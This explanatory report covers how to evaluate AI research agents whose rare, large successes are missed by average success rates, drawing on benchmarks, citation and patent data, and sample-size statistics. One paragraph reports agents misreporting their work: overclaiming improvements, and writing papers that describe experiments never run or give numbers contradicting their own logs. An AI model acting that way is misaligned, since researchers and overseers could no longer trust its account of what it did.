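# Evaluating AI research agents whose valuable results are rare and large

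## What research agents do and how they are scored

A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of research with little human help. It may propose an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiments, attempt a proof or write up the results. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well such systems form hypotheses, reports that some agents now do everything from the literature review to the manuscript. Each agent combines a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with software called a harness, which lets the model run programs, search the web and read the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together.

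AI companies already use such agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own staff, puts its systems at the level of a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, and people choose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. An agent that does alignment research is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

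### One run, from task to score

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a research task, with a fixed budget. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from five recent papers at leading AI conferences. For each paper, it keeps the data, the grading scripts and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the paper's own method. In each run, the agent tries to find a method at least as good as the one removed.

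One of the five tasks concerns tokenization, the step that cuts a text into pieces before a language model processes it. The goal is to raise accuracy on 12 sub-tasks with materials-science text, such as picking out named entities. The agent starts with a folder of code and data and a written description of the goal, and has 12 hours and $10 of model use. It may search the literature for ideas, though the testers blocked 160 web addresses that could have revealed the original method. On this task, the agents' ideas were all ways to keep chemical terms whole.

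The agent then writes its method into the code, trains a model, checks the results and tries again until it submits or the budget runs out. The original paper's grading script computes the accuracy of whatever the agent left in the folder. The testers divide that by the accuracy the human authors reached, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the published accuracy.

The grading script is the verifier here, meaning whatever decides if a result is correct. For a theorem, the verifier can be a proof checker, and for a drug, a new experiment. Sometimes only an expert can judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human researchers read two agent-written papers in depth and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The verifier can also be another AI model. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents 15 open problems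 with no answer key, from physics, chemistry and neighbouring fields. Scientists set conditions in advance that a good follow-up to their own paper must meet, and a grading model checked each submission against them.

Most scores are proxy measures, which are easy to obtain and stand in for the value one cares about. For example, accuracy on 12 sub-tasks stands in for whether materials scientists would gain anything from the method. A proxy score may not reflect that value. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes two candidate solutions whose overall scores differed by no more than noise. The one that ranked first failed on the boreal regions in the data, but the other did not. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), 50 points means evidence as good as a human reference paper's, but the benchmark does not treat every score above 50 as a validated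 discovery.

### The average success rate

Evaluators usually score an agent by running it one or more times on each of a fixed set of tasks and averaging the results, with every task weighted equally. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 machine-learning tasks that *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) builds on, uses this method. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, also weights tasks equally, although it weights discoveries unequally within a task, giving the strongest 0.60 and the runner-up 0.20. In a well-known variant, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, defines an AI model's time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

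Averaging results across tasks makes sense when the tasks are worth about the same amount. If each is worth about v and an agent succeeds with probability p, the expected total value of n tasks is n × p × v. Since n and v are the same for every agent, ranking agents by p also ranks them by value. The average also becomes stable after relatively few runs, because no single run can change it much. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, 100 runs will usually give a success rate between 72% and 88%.

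Much of the daily work in a laboratory fits this description. For example, one training run that goes wrong unnoticed costs roughly as much as another. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, passed 79% of checks on training runs, and failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, the software that serves finished models. A manager needs numbers like these to decide which chores to hand over.

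Where consistency matters more, evaluators can measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, which Anthropic calls pass^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts gets three out of three right only about 42% of the time. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and it suits work in which one good answer is enough. Research is closer to this kind of work, but pass@k treats all successes as equal, regardless of their value.

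Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that an autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, because nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, Lewis suggests, any success rate above zero may be transformative, and a better hit rate is "mere icing on the cake". That understates the value of a better hit rate, since doubling it halves the average number of attempts each breakthrough takes. But the main point stands, and some designers of agents have built on it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, usually aims for a high average reward across all attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) drops that aim for discovery problems. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) follows the same set-up, and its goal is the highest-scoring solution found by the end, so failed attempts only use up computing time.

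An ordinary average of capped scores gives little weight to a rare, very large result. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks and scored each submission from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting point and an expert's solution. This scale is sensible for comparing engineers, but a submission that changed its whole field could add no more than 1/36 to a model's average.

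### Rare hits, hard tasks and unreliable agents

A hit is a result far more valuable than that of a typical run. The hit rate is the share of runs that produce a hit. The evaluator defines what counts as a hit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always set the threshold just below the best result.

Hits matter most when value is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. Book sales are heavy-tailed, and one bestseller can outsell hundreds of other novels combined. By contrast, the tallest of a thousand people adds little more than a thousandth of their combined height. Research value appears to behave more like book sales than like height. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on copyright, uses the standard model for heavy-tailed values, the Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of a value cuts the chance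 of exceeding it by the same factor.

A low success rate may only mean that the task is hard, not that the agent produces rare, highly valuable results. In PaperBench, agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a best score of 21% in early 2025. On a matched subset, the agent scored 27% and a human baseline 41%, so the work was hard for people too. Each successful replication reproduces a known result and is worth about as much as any other, so the average success rate measures performance well.

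An agent's scores may also vary because the agent is unreliable. On a ResearchGym task about continual learning (teaching a model new things without erasing the old), three runs with GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 31% accuracy. The best run reached 80%, still below the 87% achieved by the older method in the starter folder. Li and colleagues found that their models differed more in consistency than in peak performance. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when they averaged three runs and 0.122 when they took the best of three. An unreliable agent needs repair, after which it will do every time what it now does occasionally, whereas an agent that produces rare, valuable results may already be working as well as anyone could expect.

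A rare success that beats the published record may still fall short of a hit. In ResearchGym, only one of the 15 main runs beat the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues stress that this run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the withheld human solution. It did so clearly on one of the task's two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the human solution (0.602) and the older method (0.573), so the value of the result is open to argument.

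### Agents A and B

Suppose agent A produces a result worth 1 unit in 80% of its runs and nothing in the rest, so its average run is worth 0.8 units. Agent B produces a result worth 1,000 units in 0.5% of its runs and nothing in the rest, so its average run is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units, about six times as much as A's.

An evaluator gives each agent 100 runs. Each run of B misses with probability 0.995, so all 100 miss with probability 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%. B's measured value is then zero, and A ranks first. There is another 30% chance that B has exactly one hit, which gives a measured value of 10 per run, twice the true value of 5. In the remaining 9% of cases, B has two or more hits and a measured value of at least 20 per run, so no set of 100 runs can produce the true value.

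This evaluator at least records the value of each result. An evaluator who only counts successes will score A at about 80% and B at about 0.5%, and more runs will make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

Ordinary good practice can make things worse. Anthropic advises that when a capable model fails all of many attempts at a task, say 100, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. This is sound advice for coding problems, but an evaluator who followed it with B would, more often than not, suspect the task on which B is most valuable.

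A can be the right choice for someone who can pay for only ten runs, because B then has a 95% chance of producing nothing. With 1,000 runs that chance drops below 1%, and the expected total is 5,000 from B against 800 from A. These comparisons assume that runs cost the same, failures do no harm and a second hit is worth as much as the first.

Anyone evaluating an agent like B must therefore decide what to measure, how many runs to pay for, and how to check whether a hit is real.

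The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first, even among agents far less extreme than A and B. On low-level programming tasks for graphics chips, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average over three runs, while GPT-5.5 led when only the best of the three counted.

Budget largely determines the number of runs. The same evaluation gave each model three runs per task and cost about $100,000 in model use, and three runs of B would produce no hit 98.5% of the time. Extra runs may also help less than the calculation for B implies, because it assumes that runs are independent. When Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the continual-learning task, every one had used the same basic recipe under a different name. If that recipe cannot produce a hit, repeating it will not help.

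An agent's claim to have found a hit is poor evidence that the hit is real. Only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) were real, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found clear overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 runs. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 submissions failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs. Even a good verifier is less trustworthy when hits are rare. Suppose a verifier passes every real hit from B and mistakes one in 200 of B's worthless results for a hit. It is right 99.5% of the time, but about half of the hits it reports are false.

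## How unequal the value of research results is

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each author in a chemistry index had published over ten years. Under the rule he proposed, for every 100 authors with one paper, 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) gives the general form, in which the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n<sup>a</sup> of the number with one, where a is often nearly 2. *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) reanalyzed the original data, which cover 6,891 authors, the most prolific of whom had 346 papers. On the best-fitting curve, the top 10% of authors wrote about 53% of the papers and the top 1% wrote about 17%.

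The physicist William Shockley found a similar pattern in 1957 among the staff of large American laboratories, where people with comparable jobs published at very different rates. Zener (1968), who built on Shockley's work, describes a typical case in which, over four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the papers.

These are counts of papers, though, and a chemist with 346 papers may have discovered nothing important.

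### Citations

Citations are a closer measure of value, and they are also unequal. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) counted the citations each scientist's most-cited paper received over ten years. Only 5% of the scientists had a paper that reached 200 citations.

Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals*, measured how unequally citations are spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper has them all. It was around 0.66 for the papers an institution published in a year, and 0.58 for those a journal published. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, then with a Gini of 0.66 the top 10% of papers get about 53% of the citations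 and the top 1% about 16%. Institutions differed widely in their average citations per paper, but the distributions had the same shape once divided by that average, so citations were about as unequally spread among a leading university's papers as among a minor one's.

Some of the inequality in citations comes from differences between fields, since biologists cite more than mathematicians do. But *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz-Castillo, 2013) attributed only 14% of citation inequality across 4.4 million articles to differences between 22 broad fields. Citations are also unequal within a single career. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) reports that about 15% of the papers by Nobel laureates and other prizewinners received about 85% of their citations.

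One objection to using citations is that they measure attention rather than value. Scientists find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper with many citations gains more of them, whatever its merit. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, showed that this process is enough to produce distributions like Lotka's. Notoriety also attracts citations. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) cites research in which criticised papers had high impact. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared the abstracts of nearly 20 million papers with the citations between countries, and found that leading countries get more citations than others that do similar research.

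This objection is serious because papers of equal merit could end up with very unequal citation counts. Showing that research value is heavy-tailed therefore also requires evidence from outside the citation system.

### Patents, start-ups and drugs

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations, and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the financial returns. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives the details and estimates the tail index, which describes how fast the chance of extreme values falls. Doubling a value halves the chance of exceeding it if the tail index is 1, and cuts the chance to a quarter if the index is 2.

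The table shows what Scherer and colleagues found. The top 1% column is a rough estimate from the top 10% share and assumes that the values are lognormal.

| Data | Cases | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1%, if lognormal | Tail index, most valuable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 55% | 0.87 |
| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 43–50% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 48% | 0.71 |
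| Patent licences of six universities, four separate years | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 63–67% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, two samples | 383; 670 | 62%; 59% | 23%; 21% | 0.97; 0.90 |
| Technology companies after flotation | 110 | 62% | 23% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s and early 1980s | 98; 66 | 55%; 48% | 18%; 14% | 1.22; 1.36 |

The first two rows probably understate the inequality among all patents. Those samples contain only patents whose owners paid renewal fees for the full term, DM 16,075 in total, so they leave out patents that owners gave up as worthless. The drug figures may also be too low, because the estimates assumed the same profit margin for every drug, and best-sellers plausibly have higher margins.

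Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 invested in each of the technology companies would have been worth at the end of 1995. The 110 investments grew to $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 that the same money would have earned in the NASDAQ index. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for 39% of the final value. The other 107 together would have been worth about a third less than the same money in the index. Adobe alone, just under 1% of the sample, accounted for 14.5% of the final value. This is well below the 23% in the table, so the lognormal estimates are approximate.

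Profit is an imperfect measure too. A patent on a popular gadget can earn more than a theorem that changes mathematics, and a company's profit excludes what everyone else gains. But profits and citations are flawed in different ways, and on both measures the top tenth usually accounts for about half of the total or more, so the inequality is probably not just a by-product of how scientists cite each other. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a technology programme with many economic failures may still be a good one, and that funders often have to support a sizeable number of projects to be fairly confident of a notable success.

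### Multiplying the factors

Shockley explained the unequal output of researchers at the laboratories by arguing that publishing a paper takes eight abilities: thinking of a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with the revisions. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will publish 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26, times as much. Someone who never submits anything will publish nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

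Suppose the value of a result is the product of many factors that vary independently, V = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × … × f<sub>n</sub>. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln V = ln f<sub>1</sub> + … + ln f<sub>n</sub>. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). So ln V is roughly normal, which means V is roughly lognormal.

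The values become more unequal as σ, the standard deviation of ln V, increases. If each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, four factors give σ = 1, and the top 10% of results hold 39% of the value. With sixteen such factors, σ = 2 and the share rises to 76%.

*Scientific Creativity* (2021) applies the same reasoning to ideas. If an idea must meet three criteria and its creativity is the product of its scores on them, most ideas will rate near zero and a few will rate very high. If the scores were added instead, middling ideas would be the most common, which does not match science well.

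But multiplication does not always produce much inequality. Scherer and colleagues tested this with data on industrial research projects, which had on average a 57% chance of technical success, a 65% chance of reaching the market if they succeeded technically, and a 74% chance of an adequate return if they reached the market. They simulated 156 firms, drew each of the three probabilities at random from a range around its average, and multiplied them. The top 10% of firms earned only 23.8% of the profits, much less than in any of the real data.

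The simulation may have gone wrong by giving every firm the same potential profit. Scherer and colleagues found in their most detailed simulations that opportunities are probably unequal from the start. Inequality can also grow after the invention. The technology companies' share prices moved roughly at random from month to month, and because each change multiplies the current value, the gaps between companies widened. Among the top quarter of companies, the tail index fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

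### Keeping only the best draw

The value of research results can also be very unequal because only the best result gets used. A factory with ten ways to make steel will use the cheapest. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models this by treating each research effort as a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, where a draw matters only if it beats the best technique so far.

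Even if techniques are not very unequal in quality, their contributions will be. Suppose each new technique is a random draw that contributes only if it sets a record by beating every earlier one. The first draw is always a record, the second has a 1/2 chance of being one, and the k-th has a 1/k chance. On average, 1,000 draws therefore produce about 7.5 records, and more than 99% of the draws contribute nothing, even when quality follows a bell curve. Kortum used the fact that each new record takes more draws than the last to explain why the number of patents had stayed fairly flat while the number of researchers grew.

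The distribution still determines how large the gains are. The best of K draws will typically be near the value x that one draw in K exceeds. If the chance of exceeding x is x<sup>−α</sup>, where α is the tail index, setting this equal to 1/K gives x = K<sup>1/α</sup>. Doubling the number of draws therefore typically doubles the best result when α = 1, but improves it by only 19% when α = 4. If the tail is thinner still and the chance falls exponentially, the best result grows with the logarithm of K, so each doubling adds the same amount.

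*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) shows how steady economic growth is possible with a thin tail, despite such slow gains, by treating ideas as combinations of ingredients. N ingredients can form 2<sup>N</sup> combinations, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible draws. The logarithm of 2<sup>N</sup> grows in proportion to N, so the best recipe improves steadily as ingredients accumulate. This only works if researchers can search the combinations, whose number soon becomes astronomical.

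Both models treat a draw that sets no record as worthless, and many scientists would disagree. A failed attempt can show others what not to try, and a minor paper may contain the method that a later breakthrough needs. If a hit could not have happened without 99 small results, those results should get some of the credit for it.

Scherer and colleagues studied a related problem by simulating patents whose values followed a power law and letting neighbouring patents raise or lower each other's value. These interactions distorted the distribution, though only slightly when patents could only help each other. The simulation covers patents already in use, and it does not show how many small discoveries contribute to a large one. The objection is most convincing when later work builds on the small results. It is much less convincing for the 35 companies in the flotation sample that stock exchanges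 delisted, often after bankruptcy, and that together ended with 4% of the total value.

How to value a research agent's runs depends largely on whether one run can learn from another. In a typical benchmark, every run starts from the same folder with no memory of earlier runs, so a failed run cannot help the next. If the agents share notes, it is fairer to value the whole group of runs together.

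### Lognormal or power law

The heavy-tailed distributions mentioned so far are either power laws, such as the Pareto distribution, or lognormals. Doubling a value divides the chance of exceeding it by a constant factor in a power law but by a growing factor in a lognormal, so extreme values eventually become much rarer in a lognormal. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the chance of exceeding a value is a straight line for a power law and a curve that slopes down more and more steeply for a lognormal.

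Most of the evidence favours the lognormal. Scherer and colleagues found that it usually fitted their data best, and *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* (2016) reports that it fits field-adjusted citations well for 88,835 papers by US biomedical researchers. However, Scherer and colleagues also found that the most valuable cases, which matter most for hits, often lay close to a straight line.

A very unequal lognormal distribution can look straight over a long stretch of a log-log plot. For one as unequal as the German patent values, the slope changes by only 0.3 to 0.4 for each tenfold increase in value. With a few dozen cases in the tail, random variation can easily hide that bend.

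A curve can fit Lotka's data well overall and still poorly predict the number of very prolific authors. Smolinsky compared a plain power law with one that has an exponential cutoff, an extra term that makes very high counts rarer. The version with the cutoff fit decisively better, but it implies only about a 1% chance that at least one of the 6,891 authors would have 346 or more papers, and one did. The plain power law predicts too many such authors, about 15. These errors barely affect the statistical test because so few authors are in the tail. Smolinsky found that the largest gap between the data and each curve was among authors with a single paper.

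The difference matters when estimating the average value of a result. A lognormal always has a finite average, but a power law with a tail index of 1 or less does not, so the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows. Every data set in the table except the drugs has a tail index below 1. Real returns must be finite because the world economy is, but an average that depends on a few enormous cases still takes a very long time to measure.

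### Skill or number of attempts

Some researchers may have more hits because they are better, or because they try more often. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, under which each work has, on average, the same chance of being a hit. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as H = ρT + u, where T is the number of works, H the number of hits, ρ the average hit rate and u a deviation that differs from person to person. The rule allows for perfectionists, who publish little and nearly always well, and for mass producers, who publish a lot that nobody cites. It requires only that people who publish more have, on average, the same hit rate as people who publish less.

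Some evidence fits the rule well. *And, not or* (2017) shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's own papers, which removed any real link between how much the scientist was publishing and how good the papers were. The shuffled data gave nearly the same pattern as the real data. A productive year tends to contain a scientist's best paper simply because it contains more papers.

Similarly, Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Most scientists publish it in the first 20 years of their career, but only because they publish the most papers then.

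They then tested whether luck and quantity alone could explain the differences in scientists' impact. In their first model, all scientists draw the impact of their papers from the same distribution and differ only in how many they publish. This model could not reproduce the fact that scientists whose other papers receive many citations also have more highly cited best papers.

Their second model gives scientist i a fixed personal factor Q<sub>i</sub>. The impact of a paper is Q<sub>i</sub> × p, where p is the potential of the project and comes from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21. Luck in the choice of project therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers, and the personal factor for 18%.

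An 18% share is enough to make a large difference to how often scientists produce hits, meaning papers in the top 1%. Under the model, a scientist with an average Q has a hit rate of about 0.5%. The rate is about 1.8% for a scientist one standard deviation above the average and about 0.1% for a scientist one standard deviation below it. The hit rates of these last two scientists differ by a factor of 16, although their typical papers differ by a factor of only 2.5.

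The model also contradicts a strict equal-odds rule, because Q and the number of papers are correlated. Sinatra and colleagues call the correlation slight, though it is about 0.34 by their figures. *How Many Is Too Many?* (2016) also reports evidence against the rule, since in most fields authors who publish more papers a year have a larger share of them in the top 1%. However, Forthmann and Dumas found that the rule fitted data on 50 American neurosurgeons fairly well, even though six of them had clearly higher citation rates per paper than nearly all the rest. All 50 were eminent, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary researchers.

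It is less clear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues interpret it as a scientist's ability to make use of available knowledge. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) objects that talent may not be necessary to explain their findings. It builds on a model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of those papers' references. The original model did not fit the findings, but an upgraded version could explain them.

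Q may also partly reflect a scientist's position. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) found that over 95% of prominent researchers had at least one of four advantages in their first five years, such as a post at a top-25 university or a prominent co-author. Talented people are more likely to get those posts, which weakens this evidence.

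Whether hits come at random points in a researcher's career depends partly on what counts as a hit. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* (2025) scores papers by how disruptive they are, and finds that researchers in physics and computer science published their most disruptive paper earlier than chance would predict.

The evidence as a whole suggests that more attempts bring more hits and that most of the difference between one paper and the next is luck, but that some researchers have persistently higher hit rates than others. A comparison of research agents can therefore measure a real difference in hit rates.

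### Funding that tolerates failure

Researchers may also produce more highly valuable results if early failures don't end their funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for five years at a time, usually renews the funding at least once, and lets them change direction. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are shorter, pay for a specified project, and are harder to renew without early results.

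The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It weighted the comparison group so that their earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment.

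The number of flops by HHMI scientists grew about as much as their number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became hits rose by about 41%. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks, but if the scientists had only taken bigger risks, the share of flops would probably have risen too.

The study is good evidence that HHMI's kind of support goes together with more hits, but weaker evidence that tolerance of failure is the cause. HHMI also provides more money and prestige, and prestige attracts citations. HHMI may also have picked scientists for promise that their earlier records did not show.

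### From human researchers to agents

Data on human researchers may be a poor guide to how unequal the value of agents' results is, especially when hundreds of runs use the same model. Much of the inequality among people comes from differences in ability, resources and career length, and runs of one agent with one budget don't differ in these ways. Lotka's law describes how the number of papers varies from person to person, so it has no obvious counterpart when each run produces one result.

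However, most of the inequality between results would remain even if researchers did not differ. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, the top 10% of papers have about 42% of the total impact. If every scientist had the same Q, the top 10% would still have about 38%, because most of the variation comes from the projects.

The bigger problem is that runs of the same model may keep choosing the same project, as the ResearchGym runs on continual learning did. The Q-model assumes that p is drawn independently for each paper. If 1,000 runs contain only ten different ideas, the best result will be roughly the best of ten draws. With a tail index of 1, that is typically about a hundredth of the best of 1,000 independent draws.

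Human scientists also copy each other, but they differ in training, taste and information, and they compete to be first. An agent's developers would have to create that variety deliberately, for example by using several models or starting each run from a different point.

Other parts of the human evidence should carry over better. The value of a new drug depends on the disease and the market, whether a person or an agent discovered it. If agents work on the same open problems as people, the rewards for solving them will be about as unequal. However, we cannot estimate how often an agent will solve the valuable problems from patents and citations in human careers.

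## How many runs it takes to measure rare hits

An evaluator needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing agent B produce at least one hit. With a hit rate of p, the probability that n independent runs all miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). At B's hit rate of 0.5%, that is 598 runs, which would produce about three hits on average.

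The cost per run depends on the task. ResearchGym allows $10 of model use per run, while the evaluation by Li and colleagues cost about $130 per run. If a run of a longer project costs $300, which is an assumed figure, 598 runs would cost about $180,000.

### What a string of misses rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the hit rate of an agent that has not yet produced a hit. After n misses, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, because at any higher rate, n misses in a row would have less than a 5% chance. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, this limit is roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

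After 100 straight misses, the upper limit on B's hit rate is about 3%, six times its true rate. An evaluator needs about 600 straight misses to rule out a rate of 0.5%. The exact formula is better for very small samples. After three misses, it gives a limit of 63%, while the rule of three gives 100%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. The upper limit is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 1.6/n at 80%. Each limit is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or zero.

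Even when hits do occur, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a task on which large gains depended on finding a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective. The agent found it in two of four runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93% for its success rate. Gains from ordinary engineering, by contrast, were nearly the same in every run.

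The precision of an estimated hit rate depends mainly on the number of hits. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of hits, so a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 100 hits. For B, that means 20,000 runs, which cost $6 million.

### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents takes more runs than seeing one hit. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between agents that are equally good (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With hit rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, each agent then needs about

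N = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

runs. The terms p(1 − p) are the variances of a single hit-or-miss result, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, which comes from the chosen significance and power.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Runs per agent | Cost per agent at $300 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 55 | $16,500 |
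| 5% and 10% | 430 | $130,000 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | $1.4 million |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 | $14 million |
| 0.5% and 0.6% | 86,000 | $26 million |

When hits are rare, two agents need about 70 hits combined to show that one has twice the hit rate of the other, however long those hits take to arrive. Almost no one could collect enough hits to detect a 20% improvement in hit rate.

Evaluators often use too few runs even when success is common. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated a test of 500 programming tasks ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output the same every time, did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues advise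 evaluators to calculate in advance how many runs they need.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, estimated how many runs it takes to compare methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or harness. A run means producing a new version of the agent and scoring it on the whole set of test tasks. In 171 published results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size takes between 5 and 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark, but only 6 of the 171 results were averages of more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, the noisiest benchmark, a single run per method would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

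Zeng and colleagues distinguish variation between repeated scores of the same product from variation in product quality between runs of the same method. Repeated scoring reduces only the first. If an agent has written one excellent paper, having ten experts read it gives a better estimate of that paper's quality but hardly any information about how often the agent will write another.

The runs must also be independent. If 1,000 runs come in groups of ten that share an idea, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the runs are only as informative as about 360 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

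### Estimating the average value

An evaluator can value an agent by its hit rate alone if all its hits are worth about the same. If some hits are worth far more than others, the evaluator has to estimate the average value of a run.

The standard error of an average over n runs is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single run's value. Reducing it to 10% of the average takes 100 × (s / average)<sup>2</sup> runs, which is 25 for agent A and 19,900 for agent B. Estimating B's hit rate takes the same number of runs as estimating its average value, because all of B's hits have the same value.

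If values are lognormal, the number of runs depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of value. The mean is e<sup>σ²/2</sup> times the median, and (s / mean)<sup>2</sup> is e<sup>σ²</sup> − 1. With σ = 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median, and a 10% standard error takes about 170 runs. With σ = 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and the same precision takes about 5,400 runs, costing $1.6 million. The citation model of Sinatra and colleagues has a σ of about 1. The German patents in the previous section correspond to a σ of about 2.5, which would require about 42,000 runs.

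The mean of a small sample is usually too low. With σ = 2, the top 1% of results hold 37% of the value. A sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none of those results, and the expected sample mean is then about 63% of the true mean. Other samples contain several such results and overestimate the true mean, sometimes by a lot.

The error bar is unreliable too, because the evaluator calculates it from the same runs. After 100 misses in a row, B's results have no spread, so the standard error is zero. A wide error bar is more informative. On ResearchGym's continual-learning task, Garikaparthi and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 31% with a standard deviation of 37 points. With three runs, the standard error is about 22 points, so the average is very uncertain.

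### When the variance is infinite

Halving a standard error normally takes four times as many runs. This square-root rule requires a finite variance, and a power law with a tail index of 2 or less does not have one.

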